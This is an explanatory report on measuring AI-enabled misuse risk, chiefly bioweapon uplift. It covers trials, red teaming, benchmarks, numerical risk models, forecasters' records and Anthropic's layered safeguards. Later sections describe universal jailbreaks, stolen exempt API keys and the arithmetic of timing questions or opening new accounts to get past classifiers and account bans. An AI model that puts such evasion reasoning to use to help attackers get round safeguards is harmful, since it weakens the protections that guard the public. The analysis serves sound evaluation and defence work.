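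The models probably helped a little, since most of the other results favour them slightly. The model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without, just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80 percent versus 63 percent. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. One significant result among many comparisons is weak evidence, but the model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. These steps are not independent, however, since people who fail early never reach the later ones.

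Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks to get a more precise estimate, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that the models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit is the trial's most useful result for anyone seeking a bound, because it means that the models of mid-2025 probably did not triple the chance of success at a typical task for novices with four hours of training in using them.

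### How much does hands-on knowledge matter?

One explanation for the disappointing results is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills by working beside a mentor rather than by reading, and that a model trained mainly on text therefore lacks much of what a novice needs. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this view, since a video can show a movement that text can only describe.

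Olvera adds in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attacker has to complete many such steps in sequence. If each of seven steps has a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1 percent, so an attacker who gets help with a few of them is still very likely to fail.

This is a good reason to expect most unskilled attackers to fail, but it doesn't show that models make little difference. If a model raised the chance of success at every step from 50 to 60 percent, the chance of completing all seven would more than triple, from 0.8 to 2.8 percent. Researchers would need hundreds of participants to detect a 10-point improvement in any one step. Attackers can also retry, and with three independent attempts at each step, the chance of completing all seven would be 39 percent even if each attempt had only a 50 percent chance. Real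 attempts are rarely independent, because someone who doesn't understand what went wrong tends to repeat the mistake, but a model may be able to help them understand it. The laboratory trial showed no sign of gains multiplying from task to task. Its pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, slightly lower than for a typical single task, although the interval was again wide.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), two researchers at the policy institute RAND, take the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, which creates false confidence. The paper examines a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb, and past efforts to document how to produce dangerous viruses. It uses these cases to identify what makes such technical projects succeed,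 and argues that a model can describe these elements in words. Three models from 2024 gave the researchers accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon.

Their case is strongest against the idea that laboratory skill can't be put into words, and weaker as evidence of how often people would succeed. No novice tried the advice from the conversations in a laboratory, and the bomb-maker worked with chemicals rather than living things. His is also a single success, and other attackers have failed at stages that look easier. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a nerve agent in the 1990s but released it so crudely that they killed 14 people, when they might have killed hundreds.

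Laboratory evidence partly supports both sides. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people and found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The tasks were basic, so this shows at most that the need for tacit knowledge doesn't stop beginners from doing simple work. In the larger trial, more than half of the controls learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Far fewer participants completed the other core tasks.

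*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examines the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see where people had failed. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the physical work. The original analysis credited 56 people in the model group with choosing the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 33 had used them, and only 29 of those had also used the right method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the physical work could be as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56). Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models on a step that requires no manual skill.

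This reanalysis probably overstates how easy the physical work was, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most able. Seventeen of them still failed, so hands-on skill looks like a real barrier, but a lower one than the trial's main result suggests. Better models can't do much about poor hands-on skill, but they can remove the barrier of bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the most serious mistakes.

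### Red teaming and benchmarks

Developers also use faster methods than trials, such as expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how useful it was. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to work with the model on plans for catastrophic attacks. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). The median rating was 2 (the model saved an expert meaningful time). Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

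Anthropic interprets these ratings with a fixed rule. It treats a median of 2 or more as a meaningful sign that the model has reached CB-1, the company's threshold for significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It treats ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a sign of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons with far worse effects. By this rule, the results pointed to CB-1 but not CB-2.

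Experts can notice kinds of failure that the designers of a grading scheme did not anticipate. Those who tested Mythos Preview found that it tended to propose elaborate solutions over simple ones, presented speculation as confidently as established fact, and seldom challenged bad ideas. But they had no control group, so they had to guess how well they would have done without the model. Several thought it helped users most in the areas they knew least about. One warned that this might be an illusion, because people are worst at spotting errors outside their own field.

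The cheapest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. But models soon saturate a benchmark, scoring so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. If two models score 97 and 98 on a test of 100 questions, the difference could easily be luck, and one model might be far better at harder problems that the test doesn't include. Epoch AI, a research group, found that most public multiple-choice tests related to biological risk had saturated rapidly. Models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 and then clearly overtook them.

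Once models score near the maximum on a test, it also can't be used to bound what they can contribute, because only failure at easy tasks shows such a limit. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, either. In the laboratory trial, the model group had access to o3, an OpenAI model that had beaten 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, but did no better than the control group on the main measure.

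Developers and researchers respond by replacing old tests with harder ones. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview omitted the biology and chemistry tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to a widely used biology benchmark, replaces multiple choice with open-ended answers and requires models to find information in files and databases. Depending on the model, accuracy was 26 to 46 percent lower than on the old version. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the tidy charts chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of real laboratory work. Such tests make it possible to rank models again, but their scores are no easier to convert into an attacker's chance of success.

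### Real attackers and newer models

The people in a trial may differ from real attackers in important ways. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from the models, but nearly all were close to the bottom of the experience scale. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed by Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than beginners. The laboratory trial's upper limit applies only to beginners, and the trials with trained biologists tested only writing.

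A real project would also take longer and include stages that the trial left out. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they performed the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, which made their work easier than an attacker's. But they worked only four hours a day, could not study at home, and were motivated by hourly pay and a bonus rather than conviction. Both groups faced the same conditions, so some of these distortions may cancel out in the ratio. Extra months might still help the model group more if its members learned how to get better answers from the model.

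The results also arrive late. The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. One of the trial's researchers writes in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants got access to some of these partway through, including GPT-5, which they could use only for about the last two weeks. Setting up and running the trial took four people more than a year, while a company typically has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

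The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark, so money is less of an obstacle than one might think. The post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that developers run on each model in between. This would work only if a company could respond to a worrying result by tightening the safeguards on a model it had already released, so it would not work for open-weight models.

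Even six months may be too long. Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had not reached the CB-2 threshold. By June, it had reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, but it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An upper limit from the summer of 2025 is weak evidence about such a model unless someone can also show how much newer models have improved on older ones.

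### A proposal for standard tests

Researchers have measured uplift with different kinds of participants, tasks and thresholds, so their trials are hard to compare. In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, a group working mainly at Amazon, proposed common rules in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They want researchers to decide before a trial begins who counts as a non-expert, which chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and stages of an attack the trial covers, and how large an improvement counts as "material uplift".

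The trial of the rules used an unreleased model and 527 participants with little relevant training. In each of the four fields, one group wrote attack plans with only the internet and another wrote them with the model. A third group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. This design allows the model's help in creating a plan to be measured separately from its help in improving one. Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model graded each plan at least four times, for technical quality and practical matters such as avoiding detection.

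An improvement counts as material only if, for both new and revised plans, it is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons and is at least a tenth of the grading scale. Three further criteria cover how often the model's instruction matches an expert teacher's, how often the model gives practical technical guidance, and whether the experts' estimates of success exceed the real-world success rate of past attempts.

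| Field | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Experts' average estimate that the plan would deliver the weapon | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

*Where technical and operational experts differed, the estimate is the lower average. For the nuclear field, delivery means smuggling nuclear material.*

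Fixing the criteria in advance is an improvement because it prevents a company from moving the threshold after seeing the score. The large number of participants also helps. But some of the criteria, like a saturated benchmark, do little to distinguish between models. The bar for expert-level instruction was only 10 percent of plans, and the model passed it in every field. It also gave practical technical guidance in at least 96 percent of cases.

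The rule for material uplift, by contrast, guards well against false alarms but makes real uplift easier to miss. If the two comparisons were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the chance of detecting it in both would be only 64 percent. A "no" in the table therefore means that the trial did not confirm material uplift, not that it showed there was none. To give a bound, Gupta and colleagues would also have to state the largest uplift that their data can't exclude.

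Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that the trial had exposed, and updated its filters. In a repeat of the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is encouraging, but a model trained on the weaknesses found by one test is likely to do better on that test than against an attacker with a different plan. All the estimates of success are also expert opinion, because nobody can safely carry out the plans to check them.

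## Numerical risk estimates, expert forecasts and their record

A trial might show that a new model would enable ten more out of every hundred science graduates to make a dangerous virus. To weigh that result against the model's benefits, the developer needs to know how much the model raises the probability of an epidemic. The trial covers only one step between intent and harm, so someone has to make numerical estimates for the others.

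### From a trial result to a yearly probability

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives such an estimate for one narrow threat. Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, considers attackers who work alone or in groups of up to five, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and who start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. These attackers are among the least capable today, so AI could change their prospects the most. Because the estimate leaves out states and larger groups, Righetti suggests reading it as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such models.

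The calculation compares today's risk with the risk once AI has crossed two thresholds. The first is a randomized trial in which AI enables an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. The second is a test in which graduates use AI to write attack plans, and judges from the national security community give the plans an average of 7 points out of 9. Six factors then give the expected deaths in a year:

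people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

Righetti estimates the number of people from American graduation figures, counting only those who could afford equipment costing $10,000 to $100,000, and then scales the result up to the world.

Laboratory success depends partly on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates persistence from past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, and checks the result against studies of diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. By this estimate, roughly half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, about 32 percent would continue for three months and 8 percent for a year. If a model cut a year's project to three months, four times as many people would therefore persist to the end, while a model that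 helped only in the twelfth month would reach hardly anyone.

The table gives Righetti's central values, first without the AI and then with it. The last row multiplies the four above it.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
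| Could manage the rest of the attack | 67% → 67% | 33% → 33% | 33% → 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected releases a year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.044 | 0.0007 → 0.013 |

*Righetti's own table labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his formula uses it as a success rate, and his totals fit that reading better.*

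Without the AI, the last row adds up to about 0.0087 releases a year, or one every 115 years. Righetti assumes that one release in five would grow into an epidemic, which gives a yearly risk of 0.17 percent. With the AI, the total is 0.069 releases a year, or one every 15 years, and the risk is 1.4 percent. His published figures are lower, at 0.15 and 1.0 percent. They come from a simulation that draws each factor from a range, and its middle result need not equal the product of the factors' middle values.

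The 10-point rise among science graduates would by itself take the yearly risk from 0.17 to 0.57 percent, only about a third of the total increase. Righetti also assumes that the AI doubles the laboratory success of biology PhDs and multiplies everyone else's by ten, which brings the risk to 0.81 percent. The remaining rise to 1.4 percent comes from doubling the share of people without biology PhDs who try, an assumption that no trial with recruited volunteers can test. His central values for operational success are the same with and without the AI, even though one of the two thresholds concerns help with planning.

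In Righetti's table, the science graduates' chance of success rises elevenfold. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 suggested a smaller effect, with models multiplying a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (upper limit 2.62). If everyone's chance of laboratory success rose by the same factor and the number of people who try did not change, the same arithmetic would raise the yearly risk from 0.17 percent to 0.25 percent, or to 0.45 percent at the upper limit. This is only a rough guide, since a project consists of many tasks and most of the participants were undergraduates. But it supports thezvi's view that a multiplier of 1.42 is much less worrying than a model that lets people do what they previously could not do at all.

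If the rates in the fourth row apply equally to people who lack the necessary skill, the model also implies that two or three people a year already spend at least a month trying to make such a virus, and that almost none of them has a doctorate in biology. Security agencies might know whether that is plausible. Righetti suspects that they hold private data on the question, and he rates the public evidence on it as low. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. That is a good reason to think that few trained biologists want to carry out such attacks, but it is little guide to the intentions of the much larger group of people who have never had the skill.

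Righetti's 90 percent interval for the yearly risk runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the AI and from 0.15 to 13 percent with it, so the risk today could be higher than his central estimate for a future with the AI. The ratio between the two cases, about seven, is probably more reliable than either figure, because an error in the number of people, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic or the deaths that follow would affect both cases about equally. Errors about how much the AI improves laboratory success, or how many more people try because of it, would change the ratio, and Righetti thinks the evidence on success and on willingness to try is weak.

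Righetti bases his estimate of deaths on the history of natural pandemics, with a central value of 2.5 million if an epidemic takes hold. The expected toll rises from 2,000 to 14,000 deaths a year, and he values the difference at about $100 billion. If AI could also help attackers find new viruses, it would reach 50,000. He assumes in all these estimates that nobody adds further safeguards.

The summary on GovAI's website, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, differs from the full report and has the yearly risk rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, an increase equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year or $120 billion in damage. Righetti doesn't explain the change in the full report's opening summary. The lower percentages match the median answers of the eleven people who reviewed his work, but those reviewers put the increase in expected deaths at about 6,000, so the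 website's figures probably aren't just the reviewers' and may come from an earlier draft. The difference matters little for a decision, since both versions show a roughly sixfold or sevenfold increase and lie well inside the full report's intervals.

### How far the experts agree

For a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons*, the experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent. They raised this to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain abilities, mainly matching a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. They also thought that safeguards, including protections on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, could bring the risk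 back down to about 0.4 percent.

Taken literally, these answers mean that safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. That is plausible only if attackers can't get an equally capable model without safeguards, and Longterm Wiki notes that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's lack such protections. The estimate therefore depends as much on which models other companies will release as on how well safeguards work.

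The survey's fivefold increase is close to Righetti's sevenfold one and his reviewers' sixfold one, but the three estimates are not independent. Righetti used the survey's answers on persistence when he built his model, and the institute helped run his review. His reviewers, six specialists and five superforecasters, gave their numbers after reading his, and people who see an estimate before making their own tend to stay near it. The survey also counted epidemics caused by any group of people, while Righetti counted only those caused by lone attackers, so their similar baselines cover different sets of epidemics.

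Other attempts to estimate rare attacks have produced much less agreement. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and came to vastly different conclusions. In a 2005 survey, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. A single forecast of 50% can't be proved wrong, because it is consistent with either outcome.

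Small yearly probabilities are even harder to check. If the true risk were 0.3 percent a year, the chance of twenty years without an epidemic would be 94 percent (0.997²⁰). At 1.5 percent a year, it would still be 74 percent. Twenty such years would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.3. Transformer also reports that experts still disagree about how serious the danger is because no AI-enabled attack has occurred that could test their estimates.

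Such numbers still help people find out what they disagree about. Two experts who both call the risk "serious" may discover that one expects many incompetent attackers and the other expects a few skilled ones, and these call for different safeguards. Righetti published his model as a web page where readers can change any of the factors, and doing so is probably more useful than quoting the final percentage.

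### Updating estimates of cyber risk

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so people who estimate their risk can check their assumptions against events. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2026) proposes doing this with Bayesian networks. The paper also reviews developers' published thresholds for cyber risk and finds that many relied only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and had weak links to evidence about real attacks.

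A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain factors joined by arrows. Each factor has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the factors pointing to it. When someone learns the state of one factor, the rules of probability determine how much to revise the probabilities of the others.

In an invented example, an insurer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new model can run convincing phishing campaigns without human help. If it can, 12 percent of the insurer's business customers will lose money to phishing in the coming year, and if it can't, 6 percent will. The insurer's first estimate is therefore that 9 percent of these customers will lose money.

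Testers then give the model a trial campaign against volunteers. A capable model would pass this test 90 percent of the time and an incapable one 30 percent of the time. The model passes, so the probability that it is capable rises:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

The estimate of losses also rises, to 10.5 percent (0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 6). The pass raises the forecast by only 1.5 percentage points, because the insurer already thought there was a 50 percent chance that the model was capable, and because incapable models sometimes pass too.

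A year later, 14 of the insurer's 100 customers have lost money to phishing. If the losses are independent, that outcome is about 56 times as likely at a rate of 12 percent as at 6 percent, so the probability that the model is capable rises from 75 percent to more than 99 percent. The insurer has learned far more from one year of losses than it did from the test, but nobody can correct an estimate of engineered epidemics in a similar way.

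The example also shows how a network can mislead when it leaves out a cause. Losses might have risen because criminals bought a fresh batch of stolen passwords, but the insurer's diagram omits that possibility and so attributes the whole rise to the model. A larger network can include more causes, but it has more tables to fill in, and many of those entries will again be expert guesses.

Jackson and colleagues apply their method to phishing. They break the effect of AI into parts, such as more realistic messages, better targeting of individuals, automated infrastructure and a greater volume of attacks, and weigh these against AI-based defences. They argue that developers should make thresholds quantitative and keep updating them, but they don't propose a single threshold. One reason to keep updating is that attackers' use of AI changes quickly. By Anthropic's account, attackers went during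 2025 from directing a model closely to letting it carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. By the end of that year, an estimate made at the start would have understated how much of the work attackers left to models.

### A three-step chain for novel weapons

Companies rarely publish numerical risk estimates for the worst kinds of misuse. In February 2026, Anthropic described the threat from novel chemical and biological weapons only in words. For the threat to be realized, a well-resourced group would have to try to make a weapon far worse than anything seen so far, succeed, and then use it or let it escape. The company thought each step was plausible but the whole sequence was highly unlikely.

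The risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 put ranges on these steps, which thezvi sets out in his review of it. The chance that a given group makes the attempt is 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds is 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that somebody then uses or accidentally releases the weapon is 5 to 20 percent per decade. For a single group, the two ends of the range are:

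0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

The overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are exactly ten times as high as for one group, which would fit about ten potential attacking groups. The figure of ten is an inference from the arithmetic, since thezvi asks how many attackers the company has in mind. The number matters because with thirty groups the upper end would be about 1 in 17.

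Two of the three ranges span a factor of ten and the third a factor of four. Each looks modest, but multiplied together they span a factor of 400. If the risk of something worse than COVID-19 were 1 in 20,000 per decade, a government might reasonably rank it below many other risks, but a risk of 1 in 50 would justify enormous spending.

The full 400-fold spread assumes that all three estimates are wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors were independent, some would cancel. Suppose each range covers 90 percent of the possibilities, on a bell curve drawn on a logarithmic scale. The widths then combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

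√(1² + 1² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.54 powers of ten, or a factor of about 34

One of thezvi's objections is that a country that expected to succeed would be much more likely to try, which is a reason to doubt that the errors are independent. If AI made success easier, the first two probabilities would rise together, and the smaller figure would understate how likely the extremes of the range are.

He also thinks that the individual ranges are too low. In February, Anthropic cited credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist, which is hard to reconcile with at most a 10 percent chance that a given group tries to make an unprecedented weapon. The gap may be partly a matter of definition, since a programme that works on known weapons is not necessarily trying to make an unprecedented one. His criticism of the last step is stronger, because a range of 5 to 20 percent per decade has to cover accidents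 as well as deliberate use, and laboratories have leaked dangerous agents before. In 1979, for example, anthrax escaped from a laboratory at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union.

thezvi's most general objection concerns uncertainty about the method itself. He thinks Anthropic should have been suspicious of an upper estimate as low as 0.2 percent a year, because it had said that this threat model was especially uncertain. If there is a 10 percent chance that the three-step chain has missed something important, and the real risk in that case is 1 in 5 per decade, that possibility alone contributes 2 percent per decade, equal to the top of the published range. The argument is correct, and it is a good reason to doubt that the upper estimate is a bound. But it is a poor way to find a replacement, because a critic can always imagine a larger omission.

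Even a correct range would mean different things depending on whether it includes help from AI. In thezvi's account of the chain, the ranges do not distinguish attackers who have such help from those who do not, and he asks whether the chance of success shouldn't depend on how much AI would help. If the ranges exclude help from capable models, they are only a baseline for estimating misuse. A model that tripled the chance of success would then raise the upper end from 1 in 50 to 3 in 50 and account for two-thirds of the total. If the ranges already include the model's help, it could account for anywhere from almost none to almost all of the risk. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know how much risk it adds more than it needs to know the total.

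### Earlier predictions and what happened

Forecasters have a longer record on ordinary misuse and AI progress than on catastrophes, and their mistakes in those two areas show which parts of an estimate to doubt most. A forecast can be wrong about which kind of misuse will occur, how much will occur, or when it will begin.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model to produce convincing fake news. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that some researchers considered this a sensible precaution and others a publicity stunt. In May the company began a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions while it watched for abuse. By the time it released the full model in November, the harms it feared had not appeared and alternatives were already available.

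A quiet nine months would be weak evidence by itself, because withholding the model might have prevented the harm. But even after the full model became available to everyone, it did not cause the flood of fake news that OpenAI had feared. The company predicted the kind of misuse fairly well, since propagandists and fraudsters did adopt language models once these became better and easier to use. It was mainly wrong about timing, because it expected an early model to do what only later ones could. It also gave no date or number in its warning, so supporters and critics could both claim afterwards that events had proved them right.

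OpenAI was less successful at predicting how people would misuse GPT-3, the much larger model that followed in 2020. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company explained that its early precautions had focused on dangers it had read about or studied, such as political disinformation. It then stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes. Some of these, such as advertising dubious medical products in bulk and acting out racist fantasies, had featured less prominently in its first risk assessments.

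These cases came from the company's own monitoring, which is better at catching careless spammers than disciplined propaganda units. They therefore show that OpenAI had overlooked some common kinds of abuse, but not that it had been wrong to worry about disinformation. Such abuse is easy to overlook because researchers who imagine misuse tend to think of adversaries with serious aims, while much actual abuse is petty, commercial or cruel.

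The kind of misuse seen in January 2026, by contrast, was predictable. Users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, often in public replies to the person pictured. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Researchers had warned about such images for years, and the study of open models in early 2024 had already concluded that the added risk was substantial.

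Both the scale and the source of the images were surprising. The 2024 study had concerned open-weight models, but Grok ran on its developer's own computers. xAI could therefore have blocked the images from the start, and it restricted them after governments and the public protested. A forecaster who assumed that a large company would prevent an obvious abuse of its own product would have made far too low an estimate. In the terms used for fraud, this was almost entirely an increase in volume. People could make such images before with specialised apps, but Grok let them do it in seconds, on a site they already used and where others would see the results.

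Forecasts of AI's general progress are easier to score because they usually come with a number and a date. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of these forecasts with what had happened, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

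Most of these errors concern timing, and they run in the opposite direction from the GPT-2 error. They don't justify raising every estimate of misuse, because mathematics scores and revenue depend on what models can do and what customers will pay for, while the number of attackers depends on motives that may hardly change. The errors matter most for estimates that assume a certain level of ability in a certain year. Superforecasters are good at judging elections and wars, where past rates are a useful guide, but relying on past rates may have misled them about a technology that kept improving faster than it had before.

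The Forecasting Research Institute's survey contains the same mistake on a more serious subject. Most of its experts expected AI to match a team of leading virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 appears to have done so by the spring of 2025, within months of the survey. By the experts' own answers, the yearly risk without stronger safeguards was by then 1.5 percent, not 0.3 percent.

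But the experts may also have overestimated what that milestone would mean. The laboratory trial that summer suggested that a high score on such a test is a poor guide to how much a model helps novices in practice. If so, a model passing the test did not in itself raise the risk fivefold. The experts would then have predicted the milestone too late and overestimated how much it would add to the risk. These two errors partly cancel in a forecast for 2025, but not in a forecast for later years, once models give the practical help that the test was supposed to detect.

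## Evidence from models in use: safeguards and detected misuse

Once a model is in use, its developer has evidence beyond trials and forecasts. It can see how often outsiders get past its safeguards, and it catches some people misusing the model. If the safeguards hold, the developer may be able to bound misuse while knowing very little about the attackers. The cases it catches are its best evidence about the ones it misses if the safeguards fail. Most of the public evidence of both kinds comes from Anthropic, which has disclosed more than its rivals about its safeguards and their failures.

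### Layers of protection

Since May 2025, Anthropic has kept its more capable models under a set of safeguards called ASL-3, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. The most important layer is classifiers, separate models that scan requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, but people can often overcome refusals with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that widely known jailbreaks overcome refusals in most current models that lack classifier protection. Anthropic worries most about *universal* jailbreaks, which work across a whole domain, such as biology, rather than on a single question.

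Some customers legitimately need answers that the classifiers would block, so Anthropic vets these customers by hand and exempts them. In February, one large life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people also had them. US government users with Secret or Top Secret clearances, which millions of people hold, can also use the models without classifiers on isolated government networks. For all these users, protection against misuse depends on vetting and on the customer's own security. Anyone who steals an exempt company's key, the password that connects its software to the model, also gets the exemption.

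Anthropic also pays outsiders to find weaknesses through a bug bounty programme. Approved hackers get free access to a model and try to extract informative answers to eight dangerous biology questions. A new universal jailbreak earns up to $45,000, and less general ones earn less. On average, more than 100 hackers took part each month between May 2025 and February 2026. Contractors also search criminal forums for jailbreaks and stolen keys. Anthropic decides how to respond to a jailbreak based on how widely it is known, how well the model still works under it, and how much a fix would inconvenience legitimate users.

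In 2025 the company planned to re-examine past conversations with slower, more powerful classifiers, partly to measure how often people were finding jailbreaks. By February 2026 it had lowered the priority of this work because the results had led to too little useful action. That may have been a sensible use of staff time, but it means the company learns about jailbreaks mainly from people who report them and from searches of places where criminals might trade them. It cannot tell from either source how many dangerous requests get through.

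### The sustained-help assumption

Anthropic doesn't expect these layers to stop everything. In February it concluded that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". It based this on the assumption that someone without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because making a biological weapon takes months. A jailbreak that works once, or that makes the model's answers vague and unreliable, would be of little use to such a person. The serious danger is therefore a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact and keeps working long enough to complete a project.

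Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic learned of no universal jailbreak that people could find with an ordinary internet search. Its contractors found none in private forums either, though the company admits that they may not have got into the right ones. Bug bounty participants and other testers did find some. Anthropic had fixed all but the latest, but the fixes had taken longer than it hoped. Most of these jailbreaks seemed to make the model less capable, although Anthropic had done only limited testing of this.

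In 2025 the company had predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be public on no more than one day in every five to ten. Such a jailbreak would help an attacker more if they could save up questions and ask them together. Suppose a project takes 180 days and raises 30 questions, each of which depends on the previous answer, and a jailbreak works on one day in ten, at random. The attacker would wait about nine days on average for each answer, which would add 270 days and make the project two and a half times as long. By Righetti's estimate of how long attackers persist, only about 40 percent would keep going, if waiting discourages people as much as working does. If the attacker could ask all 30 questions at once, the delay would be about nine days and almost nobody would give up.

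Repeated requests also give the developer more chances to notice misuse. Suppose a company's classifiers let through one dangerous request in 1,000, and the company closes the account after one such request in 2,000. An attacker who needs a single answer has about a two-in-three chance of getting it before the account closes. One who needs 30 answers from the same account has a chance of (2/3)³⁰, or about 1 in 190,000. An attacker who can easily open new accounts has much better odds, because each closure delays them only a little.

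### If a short exchange is enough

Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. It says it is "not in a position to have a confident view on this", although it thinks that people with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing help. If one session is enough, Anthropic says its safeguards would still reduce the risk meaningfully, because the classifiers also try to block brief help and many jailbreaks degrade the answers, but it would be less confident about the size of the reduction.

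The company's August 2026 report suggests that a short exchange would achieve little because the models have poor strategic judgement. In a review of the report, thezvi argues that one exchange could well be enough, because an attacker may already have a strategy and lack only a technique or a fact. An attacker may be stuck at only one or two points, and a single good answer might remove the obstacle.

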